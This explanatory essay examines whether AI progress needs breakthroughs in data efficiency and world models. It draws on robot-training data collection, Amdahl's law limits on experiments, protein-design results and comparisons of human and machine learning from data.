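# Does AI progress need breakthroughs in data efficiency and world models, or will incremental improvement do?

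## What is the argument that AI needs a breakthrough in how it learns?

Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Today's AI systems are far less data-efficient than people, and their developers have compensated with enormous amounts of recorded text, images and computer-generated practice. Some researchers think AI will need a new way of learning before it can master work that has left few records, especially work in the physical world. Others expect larger models, steady refinements or AI-run research to make this possible without much delay.

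Robot developers need millions of hours of film of people at work, and each hour takes somebody an hour to perform. Faster computers can process the recordings sooner, but they can't speed up the work being filmed. In the southern Indian city of Karur, Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons into plastic wrapping, and her employer has had her wear a camera while she does it three times. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) reported that the footage will help train robots to do her job, though nobody at the factory had told her so. In the same city, a company called Objectways films young men who hold robot claws and screw the lids of bottles off and on about a hundred times. Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, also describes a startup that gets gig workers to film themselves and whose customers include three leading AI laboratories.

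### How a model learns now

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build one in stages. In pre-training, they have the network predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout a vast collection of text. Whenever it gets a token wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters towards the right answer. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

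Post-training, the next stage, has produced a growing share of recent gains. One of its main tools is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When a program can compute the score, for instance by running tests on code, developers call it a verifiable reward.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of manufacturing data. Developers use computing power to generate attempts, a checker picks out the good ones, and the model trains on those. One common method has the model try each task hundreds or thousands of times. Repeating a maths problem that often only takes more chips, but a robot practising on a bottle lid needs a real claw for several seconds per attempt. The model must also already succeed occasionally, or the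 checker has nothing to reward, so developers also pay human experts for demonstrations in one field after another.

A world model might supply the practice instead. It is a learned predictor of what happens next, including what happens after a given action, in which a system can plan or practise. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats it as a function f with parameters θ, which one can write as:

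(ŝₜ₊₁, r̂ₜ₊₁) = f_θ(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the present state (claw closed on the lid), aₜ is the action (a quarter-turn to the left), ŝₜ₊₁ is the predicted next state (lid looser) and r̂ₜ₊₁ is the predicted reward. Repeatedly feeding the predicted state back into the function with another action produces a whole imagined attempt, without using a real bottle.

Researchers do not agree on what a world model is or what it should predict, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory acknowledges in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026). The team proposes a definition based on compression. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) uses a narrower definition than most, under which a program that generates plausible video qualifies only if its predictions serve control, planning or a similar purpose. The narrower definition is the relevant one for a factory robot, which can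 learn little from predictions that do not respond to its actions.

### The argument in five steps

Put together from the essays of people who hold some version of it, the argument runs like this:

1. Some skills can be learned only from events in the physical world or among people.
2. Those events happen at a rate that faster computers do not raise.
3. Present methods need very many of them.
4. Incremental improvement cannot cut that number enough.
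5. So fast progress in those skills needs a breakthrough.

Each step needs a different kind of evidence. Step 1 is a claim about particular skills, which can be tested by training a system without the events in question and seeing whether it can do the job. The answer will differ from field to field. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) contrast mathematics and coding, where a model can learn from its own attempts and fast checks, with biology, where advances may have to wait for slower, noisier or costlier feedback from the real world. Step 1 also covers skills that people exercise on one another, such as running a company successfully for decades, a favourite example among sceptics.

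Step 2 rests on measured durations, such as how long a cell culture takes to grow or a court case to finish. Hardly anyone disputes it as worded, but it doesn't rule out collecting many events at once. Faster computers do not speed up apron packing, yet a company with money can film a thousand packers at the same time. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), calculates that a thousand people who recorded their work for four months would yield about 300 years of experience of one job. So the argument needs a stronger premise, that nobody can collect enough events in parallel either. The Shanghai team believe this about robotics, where they expect no deployment of robot hardware in the foreseeable future to produce data on the scale of the internet. That is a forecast, made in an article that recommends learning from internet video.

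The evidence for step 3 comes from comparing how much experience a person and a machine each need to learn the same task. By Patel's count of words, the gap is close to a million-fold. But that count covers training from scratch, and a trained model may pick up a new task much faster. The research group Epoch AI tests this by having models repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. On 1 July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported little sign of learning. Later that year, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* named three newer models (Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2) as the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Ten is a small number of playthroughs, so the result counts against step 3 for models that have already been trained. But a computer can play a board game very quickly,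 and the result is not evidence about how machines learn to use robot grippers.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. The relevant evidence comes from past improvements and from scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Patel doubts that training has become much more data-efficient in recent years and thinks most of the progress came from more and better data. Davidson reaches a far more optimistic conclusion but also finds it unclear how much the data efficiency of training has risen. Their shared doubt is weaker evidence than a measured trend would be.

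Step 5 follows logically from the first four, but only because it includes the word "fast". Even if those steps hold, developers could still make progress slowly by continuing to film and pay experts for as many years as it takes. The conclusion also covers only the skills picked out in step 1. It leaves open how hard the breakthrough would be to find, so someone could accept all five steps and still expect the new method next year.

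### What separates a breakthrough from an improvement

A learner needs some number of examples, D(s), to reach skill level s. An incremental improvement changes part of the current training recipe and typically divides D(s) by a fixed factor k. A breakthrough changes how D grows as s rises, or where the examples come from.

As an invented example, say a robot needs 10,000 demonstrations to learn to open bottles and 1,000,000 to learn to run a kitchen. A refinement that halves both numbers leaves 5,000 and 500,000, so the kitchen still takes a hundred times as many demonstrations as the bottles. A breakthrough might cut that to three times as many, or let the robot learn most of the kitchen work from an entirely different source, such as cookery programmes.

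The second half of the definition, about sources, fits the history fairly well. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* lists four past breakthroughs and the new source of data each one made usable. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, used a large database of labelled pictures. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, did the same for the text of the internet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback drew on people's judgements of what good text looks like, and reasoning models draw on automatic checkers. The essay predicts that the next breakthrough will also come from an old idea that resurfaces, so a breakthrough in this sense need not be a new idea.

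Writers on the subject use terms such as "breakthrough" and "paradigm" loosely. Davidson counts the transformer among "techniques" and reserves "paradigm" for something larger. Chan and colleagues count both novel paradigms and more efficient training as software advances. *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the trend of improvement incremental but allows that unforeseen breakthroughs may drive it in future. Two people who disagree about whether AI needs "a breakthrough" may therefore expect the same events.

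Improvements by a fixed factor also multiply. Ten successive halvings cut the need for data by a factor of 1,024, though none of them alone would count as a breakthrough. Whether Step 4 is true therefore depends on how many such improvements remain to be found and how large they are compared with the gap, not on definitions.

### What kind of data is short, and when

"Not enough data" can mean several things, and Davidson, who credits the scheme to Herbie Bradley, separates them:

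- **Quantity:** more of the same kind of data. For the robot in Karur this means more hours of apron packing.
- **Quality:** data that shows the same skill done better, such as film of the most skilful packer, or the same film without the botched attempts.
- **Coverage:** data on skills or facts that the collection does not show at all. One of Davidson's examples is the operation of factory machines. Another is the building of a financial model in a spreadsheet, where developers have plenty of finished models and no record of the steps.

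Objectways ran into the coverage problem in its kitchen work. Many Indian households eat from steel plates, and a robot that has learned to grip steel can squeeze hard and even drop the plate without breaking it. The same grip shatters the ceramic plates common in America. More hours of video showing steel plates would not help, so the company pays Americans to film their own housework.

Better data efficiency directly relieves a shortage in the quantity of data but does much less for gaps in coverage, because even a learner that needs only one example must have that example. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the institute GovAI, makes this point in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026), published in Transformer, a publication about AI. He argues that much of what an AI researcher knows exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run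 yet. His *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) argues that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence.

Davidson also asks when a shortage would bite, and divides the road ahead into phases. Present methods continue until AI matches people at AI research. Then comes a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace on a roughly fixed stock of chips. After that AI spreads through the wider economy and learns its thousands of particular jobs. His estimates differ a good deal from one phase to the next:

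| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger pre-training | Already reduces the gains from larger pre-training | Serious if reinforcement learning generalises poorly; developers might then have to build data for many research tasks |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not significant | Harder to raise once it passes the best human work | New techniques lack the mass of human writing that explains the old ones |
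| Wide deployment | Small, once AI learns from as few examples as people do | Small, since messy data will do | Real at first; in competitive industries, AI automates most work within about a year |

Kirubakaran's job belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. The low estimates in that row all depend on the row above, because Davidson expects the explosion itself to produce a learning method as data-efficient as human learning. He agrees that without such a method, automating the whole economy would take a huge amount of data.

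### Where the camps agree

Transformer's account of the debate, which draws on Davidson, Reed and Patel among others, concludes that both sides broadly agree that human-level AI requires new discoveries and paradigms. They disagree about when these will come. Davidson's side expects the new methods soon after AI takes over the research. The sceptics think they might take five years, twenty or longer, and Reed suspects that inventing paradigms is the kind of work automated researchers will be worst at.

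People who think AI needs something new disagree about what it will be. Davidson considers synthetic data, which AI systems produce themselves, one promising route. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed want agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake".

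Transformer's summary also leaves out a third position, that present methods may be enough. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended it in February 2026 in an interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He grants that models need far more text than people and calls this a genuine puzzle, but guesses that it "probably doesn't matter". He thinks progress depends on a few ingredients, chiefly computing power, plentiful and varied data, long training and a goal that scales, and that new methods matter little. He points to GPT-1, an early language model that was trained on a narrow range of fiction and generalised badly, and GPT-2, which was trained on a broad range of web text and began to handle tasks that nobody had trained it for. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as developers widen the range of tasks, in which case a model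 would not need a large separate dataset for each new skill. He admits to a little doubt about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

Patel is sceptical, but he accepts that very wasteful training can still be profitable, at least for common office tasks, because a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. He doubts that this holds for jobs that involve unfamiliar problems every day. It also depends on being able to get the data, which means hiring experts for a common office task, and filming for as long as the packing takes for the aprons in Karur.

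## Which limits come from physics and from the speed at which people work?

More money can speed up filming people at work, but it can't shorten the time a drug trial spends following its patients. If packing an apron takes a minute, a thousand workers with cameras can make a million recordings in about 17 hours each, or two long working days. A drug trial that follows every patient for two years lasts at least two years, however many patients it enrols.

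### Gathering experience and waiting for results

Suppose a learner needs N trials, each lasting a time H, and can run m of them at once. Gathering them takes N × H / m, which falls as m rises. But often nobody can plan the next batch of trials until the results of the last one are in. If the work needs R such batches in a row, it takes at least R × H, the serial time, however large m is.

The fixed pace of events greatly slows learning only when trials are long and each depends on the one before. H is one minute for the aprons, so a robot could go through a thousand rounds of practice and correction in 17 hours, whereas five successive two-year drug trials take ten years.

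In an article for Forethought, Davidson describes a plan for a thousand people in the same job to record four months of work each, which would raise m. That makes 333 years of recorded work, which he rounds down to 300, or about eight full careers. Covering two thousand jobs this way would take two million people with cameras. Davidson is describing what the world could do if everyone cooperated, and he thinks the bigger uncertainty is firms' reluctance to share their data.

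No recording in the collection runs longer than four months, however many people take part. A thousand English wheat farmers filmed from January to April would supply 333 years of recordings, but none would show a harvest. Davidson also expects slower progress on skills specific to one role, because the AI would have to shadow the only person who does the job, making m equal to 1.

Old records avoid some of this waiting because the outcomes are already known. A company's files may show what it decided in 2015 and what happened as a result. But the records cover only the decisions that people actually made.

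### What takes long, and why

Dario Amodei did research in biology and neuroscience before he ran Anthropic, and his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes how long biological research typically takes. Cultured cells can take days or weeks to grow, with no obvious way to speed them up. Animal experiments can take months or more. Experiments on people often take years, and studies of long-term outcomes take decades.

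Both limits slow drug trials. Amodei blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need huge studies to tell such a small benefit from chance. By the usual statistical formula, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many patients. Hospitals can recruit those patients in parallel, but they still have to follow them for as long as the disease takes to run its course. Trials and approval go faster when a treatment works very well. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough.

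Ageing is about the worst case, since a drug that slows it may take decades to show its full effect. Amodei guesses that the most important missing tool is a reliable biomarker, a measurement that researchers could take now to predict how a person will age. It would be reliable only if a drug couldn't improve it without slowing ageing itself. With such a measurement, a trial might end after months.

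Engineers already do something similar with materials. To find out whether a plastic pipe will survive fifty years underground, they keep samples hot and under pressure for about a year, then use a formula to estimate how long the pipe would last at normal temperature. This avoids most of the wait, provided that heat speeds up the same kind of damage that would occur over decades of normal use.

Nobody has a comparable formula for most business decisions. A firm that opens a factory or changes how it chooses its managers may learn only years later whether the decision was right, and by then much else has changed too. Studying a thousand firms at once would make the answer more reliable, but it wouldn't come any sooner.

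### What Amdahl's law allows

In the 1960s the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much a job gains when only part of it gets faster. If a share f of the original time speeds up by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

As s grows, the part that stays slow takes up nearly all the remaining time, so the gain cannot exceed 1 / (1 − f) even if s is infinite.

Take an invented research project that lasts ten years. Six of them go on thinking, which covers reading, analysis and design, and the other four go on one-year experiments that have to run in sequence. This table shows what AI could do for it:

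| Change | Thinking | Experiments | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 years | 4 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Thinking ten times as fast | 0.6 years | 4 years | 4.6 years | 2.2 |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 4 years | 4 years | 2.5 |
| Instant thinking, half the experiments | 0 | 2 years | 2 years | 5 |
| Instant thinking, one experiment | 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 |

In this case, making thinking infinitely fast rather than ten times faster hardly helps, but dropping two experiments doubles the speed. The one remaining experiment then limits the overall speedup to tenfold. The only way to exceed that limit is to predict the experiment's result well enough that nobody needs to run it.

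Data efficiency therefore helps with only part of the problem. A learner that gets more from each trial needs fewer of them, so N falls and perhaps R as well. H does not change, because a year-long experiment takes a year however good the learner is. Only a predictor accurate enough to replace the experiment removes the wait, and the accuracy required is high when predictions build on one another. Suppose the project's scientists predict the first three results and run only the fourth experiment, which fails if any prediction was wrong. If each prediction has a 90% chance of being right, all three are right 73% of the time. If the scientists start again after each failure, they will need 1.4 years on average. With predictions that are right half the time, they will need eight years on average, twice as long as running all four experiments.

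An early attempt to put the length of trials into a forecast of AI came from Ajeya Cotra, in a 2020 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (TAI is transformative AI). Cotra defined a task's "effective horizon length" as how much experience a model must process, on average, before it can tell whether a small change to its parameters has made it better or worse. The cost of training is then:

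computing power per second of experience × effective horizon length × number of samples

Suppose a task takes a million samples to learn. If the model gets useful feedback every ten seconds, it needs about 116 days of experience. If feedback takes a year, it needs a million years of experience, and training costs about three million times as much. This wait for useful feedback is the task's effective horizon, and it can be short even when the task is long. For example, a language model that predicts a long novel gets a correction at every token.

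Cotra was estimating how much computation training would need, and measured horizons in the model's own experience. A computer can run through that experience faster than real time if it simulates the surroundings as well, but not if the model has to learn in a real factory or hospital. There, a million copies could gather the million years of experience in one year, but each further round of learning would add another year. Long horizons would also matter less if skills learned on quick tasks carried over to slow ones, which is roughly what Amodei expects from training on a wide range of tasks.

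### How much of the work has to wait

Amdahl's law is only as informative as the value of f that someone puts into it, and estimates vary widely. Amodei starts from a list of five things that limit progress once intelligence is plentiful:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells, hardware and people respond at their own pace and many experiments have to follow one another;
- the need for data, as in particle physics, where there are many theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them;
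- intrinsic complexity, since even a very powerful AI could forecast a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers;
- constraints from humans, such as the rules for clinical trials and people's attachment to their habits;
- physical laws, such as the speed of light.

Of these limits, intrinsic complexity is the biggest obstacle to replacing experiments with predictions. When small causes grow into large differences, no learner can predict the result, however data-efficient it is, so someone has to wait and observe it.

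Amodei still guesses that AI could make the discoveries that drive biology at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He thinks a shortage of good ideas has delayed many of these discoveries more than laboratory time has. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most such discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. He is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because experiments take time and researchers must repeat them to learn what they can't work out by logic alone.

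By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup is possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up at most a tenth of the time spent now. CRISPR is decent evidence that this share can be small, but Amodei chose it in hindsight, and it is a famous success. Projects that spent decades waiting for results are less likely to come to mind.

Karthik Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), applies Amdahl's law field by field. In pure mathematics, where a computer can check some proofs in milliseconds, he estimates that AI can speed up perhaps 90% of the work, which limits the overall gain to tenfold. For commercial aviation he suggests 30%, which limits the gain to about 1.4 times. AI can help design a better wing, but a manufacturer still has to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, persuade regulators and set up production, and airlines have to replace their fleets. He gives no figure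 for drugs and materials, where AI might design a candidate in hours but synthesis and testing in mice and people would still take years.

These percentages are guesses, and Duraisamy warns that the proportions could shift as AI improves. His 70% for the rest of aviation also combines very different obstacles. Metal fatigue is a physical limit, while a new production line is slow mainly because people build it, and enough robots might build it faster. The ranking of fields looks more reliable than the numbers. Axios likewise reported in *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) that AI had made major gains more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics.

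In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet and expect its effects to unfold over decades. Narayanan's slides on the paper divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a method such as the language model, companies turn it into products such as code editors, and people gradually adopt these and change how they work. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts commentary on the paper, stresses the feedback between research and real-world use. If developers learn what to fix only by watching customers, slow adoption also slows the technology's progress.

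Rare events make this worse. The British magazine Prospect explains the argument that AI systems have to encounter such events in the real world, and that this is one reason to expect decades rather than months. In principle, using more machines would speed up the data gathering. If a dangerous situation comes up once in ten million hours, a fleet of ten thousand machines encounters it about every six weeks. But a careful developer deploys ten thousand machines only after a hundred have proved safe. Each expansion has to wait for safety results from the smaller fleet, a delay that makers of self-driving cars know well.

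In a companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on AI "are (and should be)" outside the systems themselves, so an AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. As "should be" implies, some of these limits are choices. Unlike the growth rate of a cell, a licensing rule is something a government can drop if it fears falling behind. Their argument is therefore stronger as a forecast of how fast AI will change society than as a claim about how fast a machine could learn.

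### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to be extremely dangerous, think these limits are much weaker than they look. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that even very fast minds must sometimes wait for results. Their example is a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, which is only 2.5 times as fast overall, because the shopper still spends an hour in the shop.

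The supplement lists ways a better mind could spend less time on experiments. It may notice that old observations already contain the answer. It may find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many rough tests side by side. It can put several questions into one complicated experiment and untangle the results. It might order a single bacterium that makes all the drugs it wants to try, whereas a human team would order the drugs from a laboratory one by one. Or it can skip the test by building something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

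Several of these methods save time by doing work in parallel instead of in sequence, and the amount of extra work can be calculated. In the ten-year project, suppose each experiment has three possible results and each result calls for a different next experiment. Scientists could finish four steps in one year instead of four by running every experiment that might be needed, but that would take 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 experiments instead of four. With ten possible results, it would take 1,111. This may be worthwhile for a cheap test on a small plate, but it isn't feasible for a clinical trial. It is also impossible when a later experiment needs something that an earlier one produces, such as a grown animal.

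The supplement's historical examples are less convincing than its list. It points out that the Human Genome Project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the last two years thanks to better methods. That shows how much a better method can help, but the project still took thirteen years, even though it was mostly a matter of collecting data and different laboratories could read different stretches of the genome at the same time. The supplement also argues that physicists did not need to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to accept Einstein's theory of gravity, since it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. This is fair, but astronomers had taken generations to collect the observations of that orbit.

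*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues that any set of data supports only so many conclusions. For example, if someone tells you only that they have three siblings, and that the eldest is male and the next female, no amount of intelligence will reveal the sex of the youngest. The essay adds that even the conclusions the data does support may take many steps of reasoning, which take time because each step depends on the one before.

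Neither side can settle in general whether AI can get around these limits. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that most of Amodei's limits have no workarounds, and Amodei himself expects AI to find more and more workarounds over time. It is more useful to ask how often existing data contain the answer, which varies by field.

Automated laboratories can also reduce the delay. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* describes a laboratory that OpenAI set up with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model proposes experiments, machines run them, and the model uses the results to choose the next ones. The project cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. OpenAI regards iteration as the bottleneck in much of the life sciences and expects such laboratories to remove it. They can eliminate the idle nights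 and weekends between experiments, but they can't make a reaction run faster. The cell-free method does avoid one wait, because it makes proteins without growing living cells.

### A case where prediction saves laboratory work

In protein design, prediction currently reduces the need for laboratory testing but doesn't replace it. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, for instance to block a molecule that drives a disease. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that early design campaigns had to screen 10,000 to 100,000 candidates to find binders, while recent methods find them among tens or hundreds. In that study, two of Anthropic's models ran design software for one or two days at a time and delivered 30 candidates per target. Outside laboratories then made and tested every candidate. Of the 1,320 designs with usable results,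 354 (27%) attached to their targets.

OpenAI tried to rely less on specialised software. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the main experiment in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构* (2026). GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed the shapes of small binders for them. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava made 322 of the candidates, and 35 (about 11%) attached to their targets. The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had reported a hit rate of 19%, though hit rates depend heavily on the targets.

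Nearly nine in ten of the designs failed, but one round of testing produced at least one binder for every target. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, lists between 1 and 18 hits per target. A weak predictor is good enough when a laboratory can test hundreds of guesses at once. Going from 100,000 candidates to 300 cuts the number of trials about 300-fold, but it saves less calendar time because laboratories screened the old collections in bulk. Prediction saves calendar time only when it lets them skip a round of testing.

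Binding is also an early step. As oaoage notes, laboratories still have to test whether the proteins attach to anything else, stay stable, have the intended biological effect and are safe. Scores computed without a laboratory can't replace these tests. In *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, OpenAI itself called such scores "often of limited value" for protein models, since a better score may not make a protein more useful.

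After the laboratory work, a drug must be tested in animals and patients. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* puts the average time to develop a drug at roughly 10 to 15 years. If finding a binder took one year of a twelve-year programme, instant design would speed up the whole programme by 9%. Axios reported in *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (April 2026) that no drug discovered or designed entirely by AI had got through phase 3, the large trials that usually come before approval. This is weak evidence about the quality of the designs, because a drug designed with the tools of 2024 would hardly have had time to get that far.

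Proteins are a favourable case for prediction because biologists had already collected the data. Duraisamy points out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, does in seconds what used to take a doctoral thesis, but that producing its training data probably took 100,000 years of such work. Thousands of laboratories shared that work, so it took decades. No comparable data exist on the effects of a drug after ten years in the body. To predict them, a model would need to learn from people whom doctors have followed for ten years, or from a simulation checked against such people.

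## How much less data do people need than machines?

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel puts the gap at a million-fold, which is the top of the range his figures give. By those figures, a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood, while developers train the largest language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much as 200 million words, and the ratio reaches a million only at 200 trillion tokens.

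### Counting words

Researchers estimate how many words children hear by extrapolating from samples, since nobody has recorded everything a child hears. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael C. Frank (2023) gives a rough upper bound of a million words a month, and a tenth of that for children who hear little speech. By the age of five, that makes 60 million words at the upper bound and 6 million for a child who hears little speech. A 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week may have reached 400 million.

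Frank gives the training data as 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, an early large language model, and cites a leaked figure of 3.6 trillion for a later one. So GPT-3 had about 1,250 times as much language as the keen reader, and the later model had 600,000 times as much as the five-year-old in the quiet home. Frank puts the usual gap between children and models at 10,000 to 100,000 times.

Recent estimates of how many words people encounter are similar. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives 10 to 100 million for early childhood, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives about 350 million by college age. But training sets have grown several times over since 2023, so the ratio of model data to human data has risen without models becoming any worse at learning. The ratio compares the data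 each received, which may be far more than either needed. It also doesn't account for what each ends up knowing. A large model has learned dozens of languages and a good deal of law and programming that most adults never study.

A fairer comparison looks at how much data people and machines need to learn the same skill. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested the grammar of a small model, with 160 million parameters, at points throughout its training. The model's score rose from about 48%, which is chance, to 74% after some 300 billion tokens, or 230 billion words. A 13-year-old has encountered about 100 million words, so the model had used 2,300 times as many and still made plenty of mistakes. A larger model in the same family reached 80%. The paper treats the comparison with children as illustrative only, because the model read adult prose, while children hear people talk to them about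 things in front of them.

### Children speed up

These ratios measure the gap at one moment. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, published three years after his first estimate, Frank (2026) studied how the gap changes as the learner improves. He used checklists on which the parents of 1,841 children had repeatedly marked the words their children could say. The children were 8 to 36 months old and learning English, Norwegian or Japanese.

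In Frank's fitted model, the odds that a child says a given word rise in proportion to t^κ, where t is the child's age, which is roughly proportional to the amount of speech heard. If κ were 1, each hour of speech would raise the odds by the same amount. The fitted values of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,500, so a word with odds of 1 to 1,500 at age one has about even odds at age two. A child who heard "book" thousands of times before saying it as a toddler may, by preschool, repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

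Frank then trained versions of GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ stayed around 1, meaning that, unlike children, they did not need fewer and fewer examples for each new word. An improvement that cut the need for data by a fixed factor would not remove this difference. The result also counts against the idea that children simply get better material, at least as far as the words themselves go.

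Some of the speedup may have little to do with a learning method. Two-year-olds have better memory and hearing than one-year-olds, and the forms record only the words a child says, which depends on learning to talk as well as learning words. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards. Larger models do learn to learn, in a sense, but only after training on far more words than any child hears.

### Counting practice

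For years, writers cited AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained in 2019 to play the strategy game StarCraft II, as a striking example of wasteful learning. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al.) describes two stages of training. The networks first imitated 971,000 recorded human games, or 18.5 years of play at ten minutes per game, and could then beat 84% of ranked players. After playing one another for 44 days, they ranked above 99.8% of players.

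The paper gives no total for the second stage, but its details allow an estimate. Twelve learners each processed 50,000 game steps a second and saw every step twice, so each took in 25,000 new ones. A step covered about 0.37 seconds of play:

12 × 25,000 × 0.37 × 3.8 million seconds of training ≈ 4.2 × 10¹¹ seconds of play

That is about 13,000 years, or 1,100 for each learner. Published figures vary widely. HotHardware's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster* gives about 200 years, and Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses 60,000. If a professional needs 10,000 hours of practice, which is 1.1 years of non-stop play, AlphaStar needed between 1,000 and 12,000 times as much.

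This comparison leaves out what a human player learns from other players' discoveries. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests comparing the games that a self-taught program plays with all the games that professionals have ever played. A human beginner also already knows what an army is and what it means to run out of money. AlphaStar, for its part, was not short of data, since DeepMind could generate as many games as its chips could run.

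### What people know before they start

That last point is the main objection to all these ratios. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Samuel Knoche argues that most of the ratios compare an experienced person with an untrained network. He describes a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours as "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run".

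Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps. They built a simple game in which a player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and reaches a door. Then they redrew it to hide one familiar cue at a time, leaving the layout and the shortest route unchanged. A different group of 120 people played each version without instructions.

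| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks replace the key, spikes and monsters | 4.3 minutes |
| The background looks like ladders and platforms | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
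| All of these visual cues masked at once | about 20 minutes |

Very general knowledge mattered most. Players could cope without knowing what a key looks like, but they struggled when nothing stood out as worth visiting. With every visual cue masked, they moved almost at random and died 40 times on average, up from 3.3. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The real average time is probably longer than 20 minutes, since the people who quit would have raised it.

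The team also compared people with a learning program on a smaller game that the program could finish. People needed about 3,000 inputs to finish the original version and 6,500 after the team redrew it to hide what the objects were. The program, which used reinforcement learning with a reward for curiosity, needed about 4 million for either version. Hiding what the objects were shrank the gap from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold.

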